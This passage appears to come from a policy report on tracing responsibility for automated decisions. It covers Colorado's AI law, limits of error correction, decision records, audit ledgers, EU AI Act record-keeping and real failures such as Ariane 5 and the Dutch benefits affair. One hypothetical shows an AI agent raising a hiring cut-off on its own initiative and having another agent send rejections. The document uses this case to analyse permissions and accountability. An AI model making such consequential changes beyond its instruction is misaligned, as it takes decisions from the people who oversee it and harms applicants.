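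Consumer groups think the remaining rights could easily become useless. EPIC, CFA and Fairplay's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026) argues that people can't correct data they haven't seen, and that a vague disclosure can be as useless as none. (EPIC campaigns on privacy, CFA is a federation of consumer organisations, and Fairplay works on children's safety online.) The groups also wanted notices to explain how much weight a tool gives to different personal characteristics and what data its developer trained it on, which would help people question the tool's design as well as their own records. After the attorney general published draft rules, EPIC testified that many of them would still let deployers "avoid responsibility".

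Business groups object to the draft rules for other reasons. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce says companies need at least a year to prepare after the final rules appear. It also says that naming every source of personal data is unworkable when data passes through several vendors, and that disclosing scores could let people reverse-engineer a model.

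Its most interesting objection is to the draft's presumption that a tool influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output and reached a consistent result. The Chamber points out that a trained recruiter could reach the same conclusion independently, but the employer can rebut the presumption with evidence, such as proof that the recruiter reviewed the application independently. Without the presumption, a rejected applicant would have to prove what the recruiter was thinking, although the employer has nearly all the evidence.

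The law's start date may still change. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department joined the case. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes the department's involvement as the federal government's first move against a state AI law under a December 2025 executive order. In April 2026 a magistrate judge paused enforcement of the 2024 law until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

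Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, but the lawsuit could still affect it. Under the order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026), xAI must request its injunction within 28 days of the final rules, whether these implement the 2024 law or a replacement. The attorney general has until 1 January to adopt the rules. If he adopts them that day, xAI could file as late as 29 January, after the law has begun to apply. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the start date. The attorney general has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

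### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

Even if Colorado enforces its law perfectly, correcting errors has a limit that follows from what an error is. The argument has four steps:

1. Error-focused redress gives people a remedy only if the data or the result was wrong.
2. A prediction is wrong only by some standard, which is normally the thing the system is supposed to predict.
3. Somebody chose that thing, usually from several possibilities.
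4. If the choice itself causes harm, the system can cause that harm while making no errors by its own standard.

The résumé tool predicts whom past managers would have hired. If they would have rejected the applicant because of her career gap, her low score is a correct prediction. Her complaint is that the developer treated the managers' preferences as a measure of merit, which she can't challenge by correcting her data.

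A well-known case from US health care shows how much can depend on this choice. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, studied a commercial tool that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care. The tool predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that the sickest patients would cost the most. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same predicted cost. Less money went to their care than to that of equally sick White patients, partly because they had worse access to treatment.

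Suppose the tool correctly predicts that two patients will each cost $8,000 next year, so it gives them the same score. One has five chronic conditions but rarely sees a doctor, while the other has three and gets regular treatment. If the sicker patient asked for a correction, the hospital could truthfully tell her that her records and her score were accurate.

At the hospital in the study, patients with the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the programme, and 17.7% of them were Black. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the cutoff were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation at one hospital and depends on measuring need by the number of chronic conditions, a choice others could dispute.

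Using cost as the target was arguably an error in this case, because the programme was meant to help patients with the greatest health needs and the researchers could judge the target by that purpose. But they found the problem by comparing costs with health across nearly 50,000 patients, which no individual patient could have done. Some systems also lack such a clear purpose. An employer might prefer people who stay for years or people who learn quickly. Neither preference is a factual mistake, so an applicant can't prove it wrong. She can only ask the employer to explain and defend its choice, which requires a forum with the power to make the employer respond.

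The health tool's developer reproduced the finding in its own national data. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted both health and cost, which reduced the disparity by 84%. In October 2019 New York's health and financial regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made the tool, demanding evidence that the tool didn't discriminate.

Colorado's new law would add little for patients like these. It exempts most hospitals and other health providers from nearly all of its duties, except in decisions about employment. The exempt providers must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and must disclose more only when they use a tool to help decide who gets financial assistance.

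### When no single case shows the harm

Some harms are visible only across many cases. In the résumé example, the employer advanced 200 of 400 applicants from group A but only 60 of 200 from group B. At group A's rate, 100 people from group B would have advanced, so the group lost 40 places. The employer rejected 140 people from group B, and nobody may be able to say which 40 would otherwise have advanced. If all 140 were equally likely to be among them, each had a 40/140 chance, or about 29%. A court that asks whether a particular applicant more likely than not lost her place because of the disparity would then answer no for every one of them, even though the group lost 40 places.

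Other systems cause harm just by being used, however accurate they are. Spain's data protection authority fined the company Plastic Forte for using facial recognition without proper consent. Someone whose face such a system recognises correctly has no error to report, and a more accurate system might intrude on their privacy even more. Correcting errors can't help them, because they object to the organisation's decision to use the system.

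A person can also suffer a real error that the organisation had already accepted. Suppose the employer knows from testing that the résumé tool rejects 5% of suitable applicants. If 1,000 suitable people apply, it will wrongly reject about 50. Perhaps five complain and get a new review, while the other 45 get nothing. The employer can excuse all 50 rejections the way programmers once excused bugs. Correcting five of them wouldn't require anyone to explain why 5% was acceptable, or whether the mistakes fell mostly on one group.

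The 5% figure also depends on what the employer means by a suitable applicant. If it means someone past managers would have hired, its tests won't count rejecting a qualified person with a career gap as a mistake. So the published error rate could fall while the tool kept excluding the same people.

### What followed 1,060 incidents

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined what followed 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of reported harms and controversies involving AI. They identified 671 incidents with a substantial response, such as a refund or a redesign, and used a random 200 of these to develop ten categories of response. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, then read the summary and linked articles for each incident in the full collection and recorded which responses had occurred and who had made them. On 200 incidents that people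 had also coded, the model matched the human coding 87% of the time for the type of response and 79% for who was involved.

| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Statement by the responsible party, including denials | 51.0% |
| Investigation | 33.7% |
| Start of legal action | 16.6% |
| Removal of content or product recall | 11.4% |
| Penalties, such as fines or dismissals | 10.8% |
| Change to the system's design | 10.6% |
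| Public outcry | 9.0% |
| Change in law or policy | 7.5% |
| Compensation | 6.1% |
| Permanent end to a product or feature | 4.4% |

Overall, 25% of incidents led to what the researchers call a remedy, meaning penalties, compensation, removals or recalls. Reform, which covers changes to designs, laws and policies as well as discontinued products, followed 20% of incidents. One incident can have several responses. These totals depend on how the researchers group the responses, and Xiao and colleagues' preprint gave 15% for remedy and 28% for reform. The figures for individual responses are easier to interpret. Companies or other responsible parties made a public statement about eight times as often as anybody provided compensation.

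The study also gives some evidence about who gets results. Regulators and other government bodies imposed penalties in 101 of the 114 incidents with penalties, while affected people mostly appeared as critics or claimants. Affected users started legal action in 84 incidents and affected non-users in 27, compared with 44 for advocacy groups and 23 for regulators. These counts contradict Xiao and colleagues' statement that regulators and advocacy groups started legal action more often than the people directly affected. Many affected people do go to court, but the researchers found that few of the cases had reached a resolution.

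These percentages describe incidents that attracted public attention, since the repository relies mainly on news reports. The study probably misses many small, successful corrections, such as a bank quietly fixing a customer's record. It would also miss private settlements and unannounced design changes. The coding errors matter most for rare responses. If the model had wrongly recorded compensation in 2% of incidents, those errors would account for about a third of the 6.1%. The study also doesn't separate harms caused by errors from other harms, so it can't show that a focus on errors is why remedies were uncommon in the reported cases.

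### Quick corrections and collective remedies

Error correction is still worth having. An applicant whose background check contains someone else's conviction needs the record fixed before the employer fills the job, and a lawsuit would take too long. To get it corrected, she doesn't have to prove discrimination, find out who designed the system or show that anyone was careless. Checking a date or a name usually costs the company little. These errors can also affect many people. In one incident in the repository, the background-check company General Information Services and a subsidiary provided $10.5 million in relief to people affected by inaccurate reports.

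Corrections can also reveal a wider problem if someone counts them. If 30 applicants report that the résumé tool misread the same date format, the developer has good evidence of a fault in its software. But complaints about accurate scores won't appear in that count, so a low number of corrections is weak evidence that the tool treats people fairly.

Collective complaints can address harms that individuals can't prove. The 140 rejected applicants from group B could together seek the selection rates, the scores and the reason for the cut-off. A court or regulator could order a new review of all 140 applications, or divide compensation for 40 lost opportunities among all 140 applicants, without having to identify the 40 who lost places. Similar group claims already exist in other areas, such as the class action over misleading tipping practices that DoorDash paid $2.5 million to settle.

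But people first have to discover that they belong to a group. Rejected applicants rarely know one another, and Xiao and colleagues note that affected communities often lack the money and institutional support to organise, especially when a harm is spread thinly or its legal status is unclear. An advocacy group or trade union could bring a complaint for them. The EU AI Act gives consumer organisations a similar route by bringing the Act under the EU's law on representative actions, but that law protects consumers, so it may not help job applicants.

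A regulator can act without waiting for victims to find one another, and can order changes that correcting one person's data would not bring about. The US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years and required new privacy and oversight measures. The ban addressed whether the company should use the technology at all. Regulators' powers are therefore better suited to dealing with harmful targets, cut-offs and uses than a right to correct data is. But regulators choose which cases to pursue and may have few staff. New York City's hiring law relied on complaints, which people rarely made, and Colorado has budgeted for less than half a post.

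Colorado's attorney general would also need evidence of who made the harmful choice. The new law requires developers and deployers to keep records for three years, but only those "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" with it, such as version numbers, change logs and update notices. A developer could keep all of these without recording why it chose past hiring as the target, and an employer could keep them without recording who raised the cut-off.

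## What would have to be written down for responsibility to be traced?

Colorado's law doesn't require a decision record, which is a note, written when the choice is made, of who chose what, why, on what evidence and from which options. The timing matters because people who know how a choice turned out can honestly misremember why they made it.

### A method from administrative law

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) borrows a method from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. A court reviewing such a decision generally looks at how the official reached it, not whether the outcome was right. The official must consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, rely on accurate facts, avoid even the appearance of bias, and not hand the decision over entirely to someone else. English law has no general duty to give reasons, so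 judges have long had to review decisions without an explanation of the official's thinking.

Cobbe and colleagues argue that people can review automated decisions in much the same way. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether the résumé tool took something irrelevant into account, such as a career gap. Without having to understand the model's calculations, she can look at which features the developer selected, what data it trained the tool on, what the employer entered for a particular applicant, and which scores the recruiters relied on.

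They call a system "reviewable" if the organisations behind it keep the records such a review would need. They divide a system's life into four stages with twelve steps.

| Stage | Steps | A useful record in the résumé case |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Why the employer wanted a tool, and what its contract lets it demand from the developer |
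| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Why the developer chose its training target, and which targets it dismissed |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The cut-off in force, each score, and what happened to each applicant |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who looked into a complaint, what they found and whom they told |

Commissioning and model building mostly belong to the input stage, while decision-making runs from the output stage to the impact stage. Investigation has no equivalent in the results chain. Including it means the employer must also be able to account for how it handled complaints.

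Companies sometimes hide this information, but Cobbe and colleagues think much of it goes unrecorded because nobody realises anyone will need it. They call this "unwitting opacity". A university that predicts student success from grade averages, for instance, has decided to treat grades as a measure of success. The staff who made that decision may see it as a technical detail and never record their reasons.

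Recording everything would create a different problem, because reviewers would struggle to find what they need. Cobbe and colleagues therefore set four tests:

- A record should be relevant to the person who has to answer and to the forum they answer to.
- It should be accurate, which includes being complete and representative.
- It should be proportionate, with about as much detail as the forum is likely to need.
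- It should be comprehensible to that forum.

If a tribunal were hearing a rejected applicant's claim, the email in which a manager raised the cut-off could pass all four tests, but a file of every calculation the model made that day would probably fail the last two.

The accuracy test is hard to meet because the record has to describe what people actually did. The employer's written procedure might require a recruiter to read every application before rejecting it. If the recruiters stopped doing so after a month, an investigator who had only the procedure would wrongly conclude that they had read every application they rejected.

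Cobbe and colleagues borrow from English administrative law only the practice of following a decision from its beginnings to its consequences. They don't argue that private companies should meet the legal standards for public bodies. But English administrative law also has courts that can demand an account of a decision and quash it, and people who apply for jobs at private companies usually have no equivalent.

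### Records about a system and records made by it

People write some of the records in the table, and software generates the others. A log is a record that the system makes automatically while it runs. For one applicant, it might show that version 8 of the résumé tool gave her a score of 68 at 10:32 on 4 May, that the cut-off was 75, and that the system then sent a rejection. A decision record describes a decision about the system, and a person has to write it. It might show that the head of recruitment raised the cut-off to 75 on 20 April to reduce the number of interviews.

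An investigator needs both logs and decision records, because the log links an applicant to a setting and the decision record links that setting to a person. Logs are easy to keep and can cover every applicant, but they don't include reasons. Decision records do, but they cover only the choices that somebody thought worth recording, and the person writing them can leave things out or lie.

Developers already write some records about their systems. A datasheet describes a dataset, including why and how it was collected. A model card describes a trained model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. Either could show that the résumé tool learned from past hiring decisions. But the developer usually writes the model card at release, so it can't show what the employer did with the tool a year later.

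### Following data, purposes and internal decisions

In computing, the "provenance" of data is a record of where it came from, where it went and what was done to it. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) propose using such records to trace decisions through systems that belong to several organisations. They point out that an organisation usually can't see what happens to data after it passes to the next one.

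Suppose a woman applies for a job through a job site. Another company's software extracts her employment dates, the résumé tool scores them, and the employer's own system sends the rejection. If the extraction software drops one of her jobs, the résumé tool will work correctly but score her on a career gap she never had. A provenance record would show that the job was present when her application left the job site and missing when it reached the résumé tool, which would point to the extraction company. Singh and colleagues note that these records can also clear an organisation, and that a company could require them from its suppliers by contract.

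The trail ends wherever an organisation doesn't record or share its part. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead-ends in X's recommendation code. They note that earlier research had set out what should be traceable but had not mapped where the trail breaks in a large platform's live system.

Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) defines traceability as establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. Even an unbroken trail of data won't show that purpose. To meet this definition, the developer's records would have to link the penalty for career gaps to the training target, and the training target to what the developer was trying to achieve.

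A clear link to a purpose doesn't make a choice acceptable. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on software engineering with AI agents, notes that some engineering standards already define traceability partly in terms of each component's reason for existing. But recording a reason doesn't establish that it is good enough. The cut-off of 75 can be traced to the employer's wish for fewer interviews, but a forum has to decide whether that wish justifies the effect on group B.

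All of this also depends on somebody getting busy engineers to write things down. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, give that job to internal auditors, who work alongside the product team before a system's release. Their procedure has five stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors review the intended use and assess its likely social impact.
2. Mapping: they list who contributed to the system, interview them and start identifying ways it could fail.
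3. Artifact collection: they gather datasheets, model cards and design documents, using a checklist to find what is missing.
4. Testing: they try to make the system fail and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's declared principles and agree with the engineers on what to fix.

The documents go into a "design history file", an idea borrowed from the medical device industry, where US law requires manufacturers to document the design process. The file should let someone reconstruct the key decisions later.

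An audit done before release can also record a decision not to go ahead, which no log could do because a cancelled system never runs. Raji and colleagues imagine a consultancy that audits two of its projects, a smile detector for photo booths and a tool that screens families for child abuse. The consultancy improves the smile detector and could release it, but might cancel the screening tool.

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and that their work could become reputation management. Another weakness is that if documents are missing, the auditors may get the product team to write them afterwards, or write them themselves. This fills gaps before testing, but an explanation written in September is weaker evidence of what the team thought in March. The file should at least record when each document was written.

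### What the EU AI Act requires companies to record

The EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties for high-risk systems. These duties will apply to hiring tools from December 2027. The developer must prepare technical documentation, and the system must be able to produce logs.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the documentation to state the system's purpose, what the developer designed it to optimise, and the key design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them. The developer must describe how it obtained, selected and labelled its training data. It must also describe the measures it used to test for potentially discriminatory effects, and include test reports signed and dated by the people responsible. It must describe relevant changes it makes to the system over time.

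These rules would cover much of what the output audits couldn't. The résumé developer would have to explain why it trained the tool on past hiring. If nobody ran the group comparison for version 7, the file should contain no signed report of it.

Annex IV still leaves gaps in what the developer must record. It requires signatures on test reports, but not the name of the person who chose the training target, and it doesn't expressly require a list of rejected alternatives. The developer must describe trade-offs, but only those it made when choosing technical ways to meet the Act's requirements. A developer could therefore give a sensible reason for using past hiring decisions as the target without mentioning that it had considered job performance and found the data too expensive.

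The logging rules are much less specific. Under *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to automatically record events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system's operation. *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, suggests meeting these duties by logging each prediction and using identifiers to link a model to the data and training run that produced it.

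Article 12 of the Act sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. The Act sets no equivalent minimum for hiring tools, so it has no specific requirement to record who confirmed a rejection.

| Choice in the résumé example | What the documentation and logs would show |
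|---|---|
| Using past hiring as the training target | The choice and its rationale, but not necessarily who made it |
| Rejecting another target | Nothing, unless the developer volunteers it |
| Releasing version 7 without a group comparison | A missing test report |
| Buying a tool instead of having people read every application | Nothing |
| Raising the cut-off from 60 to 75 | Perhaps the new setting, but not who changed it or why |

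The last two rows are blank or nearly blank because Annex IV covers the developer's choices but not the employer's. Other laws may fill part of the gap. Cobbe and colleagues point out that the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment in some cases, including when an extensive evaluation of people leads to decisions with significant effects. An employer required to write one would have to consider why it needs the tool, but it could still change the cut-off a year later without recording a reason.

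The two kinds of record also last for very different periods. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires developers to keep the technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market. They must give it, along with any logs they control, to a national authority that makes a reasoned request. The minimum for deployers' logs is only six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, draft compliance notes from the company BAUER GROUP. An applicant who learned of a pattern of rejections after a year might find that her own score had been deleted, even though the developer's reasons were still on file.

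Even a complete log can miss the human side of a decision, however long it is kept. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or failed oversight. For example, a log might show that a recruiter clicked "confirm" on 340 rejections, but not whether she thought it was her job to check them or whether she could see anything except the scores.

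### A ledger for language models

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose combining logs and decision records in one chronological ledger. They argue that model cards and datasheets are snapshots, and that the tools engineers use to track their work often omit who approved a change and why.

Their ledger would cover a language model from the selection of its training data to its daily use. Software would automatically record events such as the start of training, a test result, a release, a changed setting or a safety filter blocking something. People would enter three further types of event:

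- an approval, such as permission to release a version;
- a risk waiver, which allows a departure from the normal controls under stated conditions;
- an attestation, which is a formal statement that, for instance, the testing is complete.

Each of these entries would record the person responsible, the reason, the model or dataset concerned, any limits on the decision and the supporting documents. The format has no field for rejected options, although people could mention them in the reason.

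To make later changes detectable, the ledger links its entries with a "hash chain". A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing even one character of the text produces a completely different code. The code for each entry depends on that entry and on the code before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the content of entry i, hᵢ is its code, and H is the hash function. Suppose the employer's fourth entry records the new cut-off, and somebody later changes the entry's date. The entry no longer matches its code. If they recalculate that code, the fifth entry no longer matches its own, and so on to the end of the ledger.

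The chain alone doesn't stop someone who controls the whole file from changing the fourth entry and recalculating every later code, or from deleting the last few entries. The file would still pass the check. To catch this, somebody else needs an earlier copy of one of the codes. Ojewale and colleagues suggest digital signatures and outside timestamping services as stronger protection. But these can't reveal a decision that nobody entered, or a reason that was false when it was entered.

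The proposal also allows for companies that won't share their files. The résumé developer could give the employer a signed reference to its test report, with the report's hash and the version number. The employer wouldn't see the report, but a court that later obtained it could use the hash to confirm that the developer hadn't replaced it with a more favorable one.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small software library to show that the idea is practical. It connects to common tools for training and running models, lets staff enter approvals and waivers, and checks the hash chain. They used it to produce a short sample ledger, and they say that adding the library takes modest effort. They didn't measure its cost or speed, or watch any investigator use it.

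Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the benefits of a ledger with two invented cases. In one, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The ledger would show which version was running, what its settings were and who had approved it, but the bank would still have to interview staff and study the conversation to learn why the advice was bad. The researchers accept that a ledger establishes the order of events but not their causes.

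### When AI agents act for someone

Tracing responsibility becomes harder when software chooses its own steps. An AI agent pursues a task by using tools, such as email or a database, and sometimes by giving work to other agents. Ojewale and colleagues note that ledgers for systems with many components would need shared formats and a way to match events from different components.

Suppose a recruiter tells an agent to fill 260 interview slots with the strongest applicants. The agent finds that 432 people pass at a cut-off of 60, so it raises the cut-off to 75. It then has a second agent email everyone who scored below 75. An ordinary log might contain the line "recruitment agent changed cut-off from 60 to 75". Anyone who read no further than that line would be blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum warned against.

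*SA-8(22) Accountability And Traceability*, reproduced by myctrl.tools, is a security principle from NIST, the US standards institute. Under it, people should be able to trace security-relevant actions to the entity on whose behalf the system takes them. NIST wrote the principle for security, but it suits agents well. The record of the second agent's emails has to lead through both agents to the recruiter and the employer, rather than stop at the first agent's request.

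The agents' records would therefore need details that an ordinary log may lack. They would have to include the recruiter's original instruction and link each later action to the instruction or hand-off that led to it. They would also have to show what the agent had permission to do, who granted that permission, and whether a person approved the new cut-off before it took effect. If someone did, the record should include what the agent showed them, since approving "fill 260 slots" is different from approving "raise the cut-off to 75 against the developer's advice".

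These details could change who has to answer. If the HR director authorised the agent to adjust cut-offs, the director should explain that decision. If the director allowed it only to schedule interviews, but the IT department gave it full access to the hiring system, the IT department has more to explain. If the agent's permissions barred it from changing settings but a fault let it do so, the company that supplied the agent should explain the fault.

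An agent can also generate a reason for what it did, and that text is worth keeping. But it is an output of the system and could be wrong about what produced the action, so it shouldn't replace a reason from the person who set the task or granted the permission.

### Tracing one rejection

The résumé example without agents shows how decision records could work together. In this version, the developer avoided using past hiring as its target, and the employer raised the cut-off. Suppose the two companies kept these five entries between them.

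| Date | Person | Decision | Reason and evidence | Rejected option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | Developer's research lead | Training target: train the tool to predict employees' performance ratings | Past managers rarely hired people with career gaps | Past hiring decisions, which would have provided more data |
| 15 September 2025 | Developer's head of product | Test results: release version 8, recommend a cut-off of 60 and warn against a higher one | Impact ratio of 0.88 at 60, but the groups diverge above it; a career gap can still cost about 11 points | Delay the release to reduce the remaining penalty |
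| 12 January 2026 | Employer's HR director | Purpose: use the tool to reject applicants automatically | Two recruiters can't read 600 applications | Use the scores only to decide whom to read first |
| 20 April 2026 | Employer's head of recruitment | Cut-off change: raise it from 60 to 75 | Expected to reduce interviews from 432 to 260; has read the manual's warning | Keep 60 and hold shorter interviews |
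| 8 June 2026 | Employer's complaints reviewer | Complaint review: uphold a rejection | The tool read the résumé correctly | Reread every application that scored from 60 to 74 |

The complaint came from an applicant with a career gap, whom the employer rejected on 4 May. An investigator would start with the log, which shows that version 8 gave her a score of 68, below the cut-off of 75. Rerunning her résumé without the gap gives a score of 79.

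She would have passed the old cut-off by 8 points. The entry for 20 April names the head of recruitment as the person who changed it. The entry also shows that this person had read the developer's warning, so the employer can't claim that nobody told it about the risk.

Her score can be traced to the developer. The career gap lowered it by 11 points, and without that penalty she would have passed even with the cut-off at 75. She would also have passed with the penalty if the cut-off had been lower. Both companies therefore caused the rejection, so asking which one caused it can't separate them.

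The reasons and rejected options are more helpful. The developer rejected a target it expected to be worse for people with career gaps, measured the penalty that remained, and recommended a cut-off that limited its effect. According to the entry for 20 April, the employer knew about the warning and went ahead to save interview time, so it has the most to explain. The developer also has something to explain, since it knew about the penalty and released the tool anyway, and a court could ask why it didn't delay.

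The developer would have more to explain if the entries were different. Suppose the research lead had chosen past hiring as the target because the data was cheaper, and the tests had found an impact ratio of 0.60 at a cut-off of 60. Suppose also that the head of product had released the tool without a warning, and the employer had kept the recommended cut-off. If the applicant scored 55 with her career gap and 66 without it, the entry about the training target would matter most. The employer would mainly have to explain why it hadn't checked the results itself.

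The higher cut-off excluded 172 people who would have passed at 60. They were 100 of the 300 people from group A who would have passed, and 72 of the 132 from group B. During the complaint review, the reviewer considered rereading all 172 applications but only checked one résumé for errors. After 8 June, the employer could no longer say that nobody had thought of a wider review.

The entry for 20 April is the most useful one for separating the employer's responsibility from the developer's, but the AI Act's documentation and logging rules wouldn't require the employer to write it.

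## Have records let investigators find who was responsible in real failures?

Investigators rarely get a file as orderly as the five entries in the résumé example. Five real failures show what they have had to work with instead. For each, the useful questions are at which stage the harm began, what evidence showed it, who could demand that evidence, how long the answer took and who bore the consequences. The cases are famous and most involve governments, so they can't show how often records help.

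### A launch failure explained in six weeks

The first Ariane 5 rocket, which used no AI, veered off course and broke up about half a minute after lift-off on 4 June 1996. In *Accountability in Computer Systems*, Kroll (2020) puts the direct losses at about $370 million. The heads of the European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, appointed the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, which started work on 13 June. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), is dated 19 July, 45 days after the launch.

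The board began with telemetry, the data the rocket had sent to the ground, which quickly narrowed the search for the cause to two identical units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Searchers recovered both from an area of swamp and savanna near the launch pad. The units' memory still held the conditions at the moment of failure, which helped a great deal because the telemetry lacked some information about the unit that had failed last.

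The software in each unit tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format too small to hold it. The backup unit shut down, and the active one followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic information to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened. The software came from the earlier Ariane 4, whose horizontal velocity built up much more slowly. The function that needed the conversion served no purpose on Ariane 5, but the project had kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

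Using documents and code, the board traced the failure further back, to a design choice. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and had protected four of them. They left three unprotected because the computer had a maximum workload target of 80%, and because they reasoned that those three values were physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was wrong for horizontal velocity. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so nobody tested the units against it.

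In the terms used for AI systems, the harm began at the input stage. The board identified the choice and the reasoning behind it but named no individual who had made it. Partners at several contractual levels had decided jointly which variables to protect. The board found no reference to the justification in the source code, and wrote that the volume of documents had unintentionally obscured the assumption from outside reviewers. One of its recommendations was to "give the justification documents the same attention as code".

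According to Kroll, nobody held any individual or part of the development team directly responsible. Programmers, designers, test engineers and managers could each have exposed the problem, but each group focused on its own part of the project. Kroll doesn't think this was necessarily a failure of accountability, because ESA was clearly responsible for the accident and could make the whole development organisation change how it worked.

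The board had several advantages that people investigating an AI system may lack. Everyone could see that the rocket had failed, and when. The agencies that ran the programme wanted the answer, and the project teams gave the board open presentations and extensive documents. The board was asked to find causes and recommend corrections, not to decide whom to punish, which may have made engineers more willing to talk.

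### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many of them to repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), concluded that the authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It also criticised ministers, parliament and the administrative courts.

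Part of the problem was a model the authority used to score benefit applications for risk and send the riskiest to staff for checking. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in July 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. An auditor with the list of indicators would have seen this one at once, and an auditor without the list could have found it by submitting pairs of applications that differed only in nationality.

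Such an audit would still have missed much of what ruined these families. For years the authority interpreted the law to mean that a parent who couldn't prove a small part of her childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit. If she had received €10,000 and couldn't document €200 of her own contribution, the authority could demand all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019. Officials also ran group investigations, stopping payments to the clients of childminding agencies they suspected. Even a model with no bias would have sent parents into this system, because the repayment rule did its damage at the outcome stage, after the input stage where the nationality indicator was chosen.

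The most revealing document was a legal memo from March 2017, in which Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the benefits office, advised its managers that the office had acted wrongly in one of the group investigations and should compensate the parents. The managers didn't follow her advice. The National Ombudsman criticised the same investigation that August, but an ombudsman's recommendations don't bind the government. Parliament did not see the memo until October 2020. Some parents who asked for their own files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

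The parliamentary committee, set up in July 2020, could demand documents and question witnesses under oath. It took about five months to report, but by then more than six years had passed since the authority stopped the payments that Palmen's memo was about.

The government resigned in January 2021 and promised at least €30,000 to each eligible parent. The Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million that December. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, so the consequences were political and financial, and institutions bore them.

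### Refunds for students after the DUO audits

A later Dutch case shows what reviewers can do when an agency gives them its data. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, paid more to students who lived away from their parents. To find students who were lying about their address, it used a simple risk profile with three criteria, which gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students and those living close to their parents. Staff used the scores in choosing whom to investigate, and inspectors then visited some students at home.

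In June 2023, Dutch journalists reported that a strikingly large share of the students accused of fraud had a migration background. The education ministry stopped using the risk profile and commissioned outside reviews. The accounting firm PwC examined the whole process, and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, examined the profile in *Preventing Prejudice* (2024).

The profile did not mention migration background, and DUO did not hold that information, so Algorithm Audit later obtained group-level figures on the students' origins from the national statistics office. Testing the profile from outside would have shown that vocational students got higher scores, but not how this affected students with a migration background without data on who those students were.

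The reviewers could also examine the steps that followed the score, including the choices staff made by hand. They needed this because the bias could have come from the profile, the staff or both. In March 2024 the education minister accepted that the checks had indirectly discriminated without sufficient justification, and apologised.

In November 2024 the government announced about €61 million in refunds to more than 10,000 students. It included students who had broken the rules as well as those who hadn't, because it concluded that it had gathered the evidence through discriminatory selection. Students therefore didn't have to prove that the decisions about them were mistaken, which error-focused redress would have required, and nobody had to establish which official had chosen the three criteria.

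The reviewers had this access because the ministry had asked them to investigate. They took about nine months to reach their first findings, but DUO had used the profile for around ten years before journalists raised concerns about it.

### The advice missing from the Robodebt investigation

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning. To look for people who had been overpaid benefits, it spread their annual income from tax records evenly over the year.

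Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 per fortnight. She therefore appears to have failed to report A$13,000 while on benefits, and the government can claim that she owes it money.

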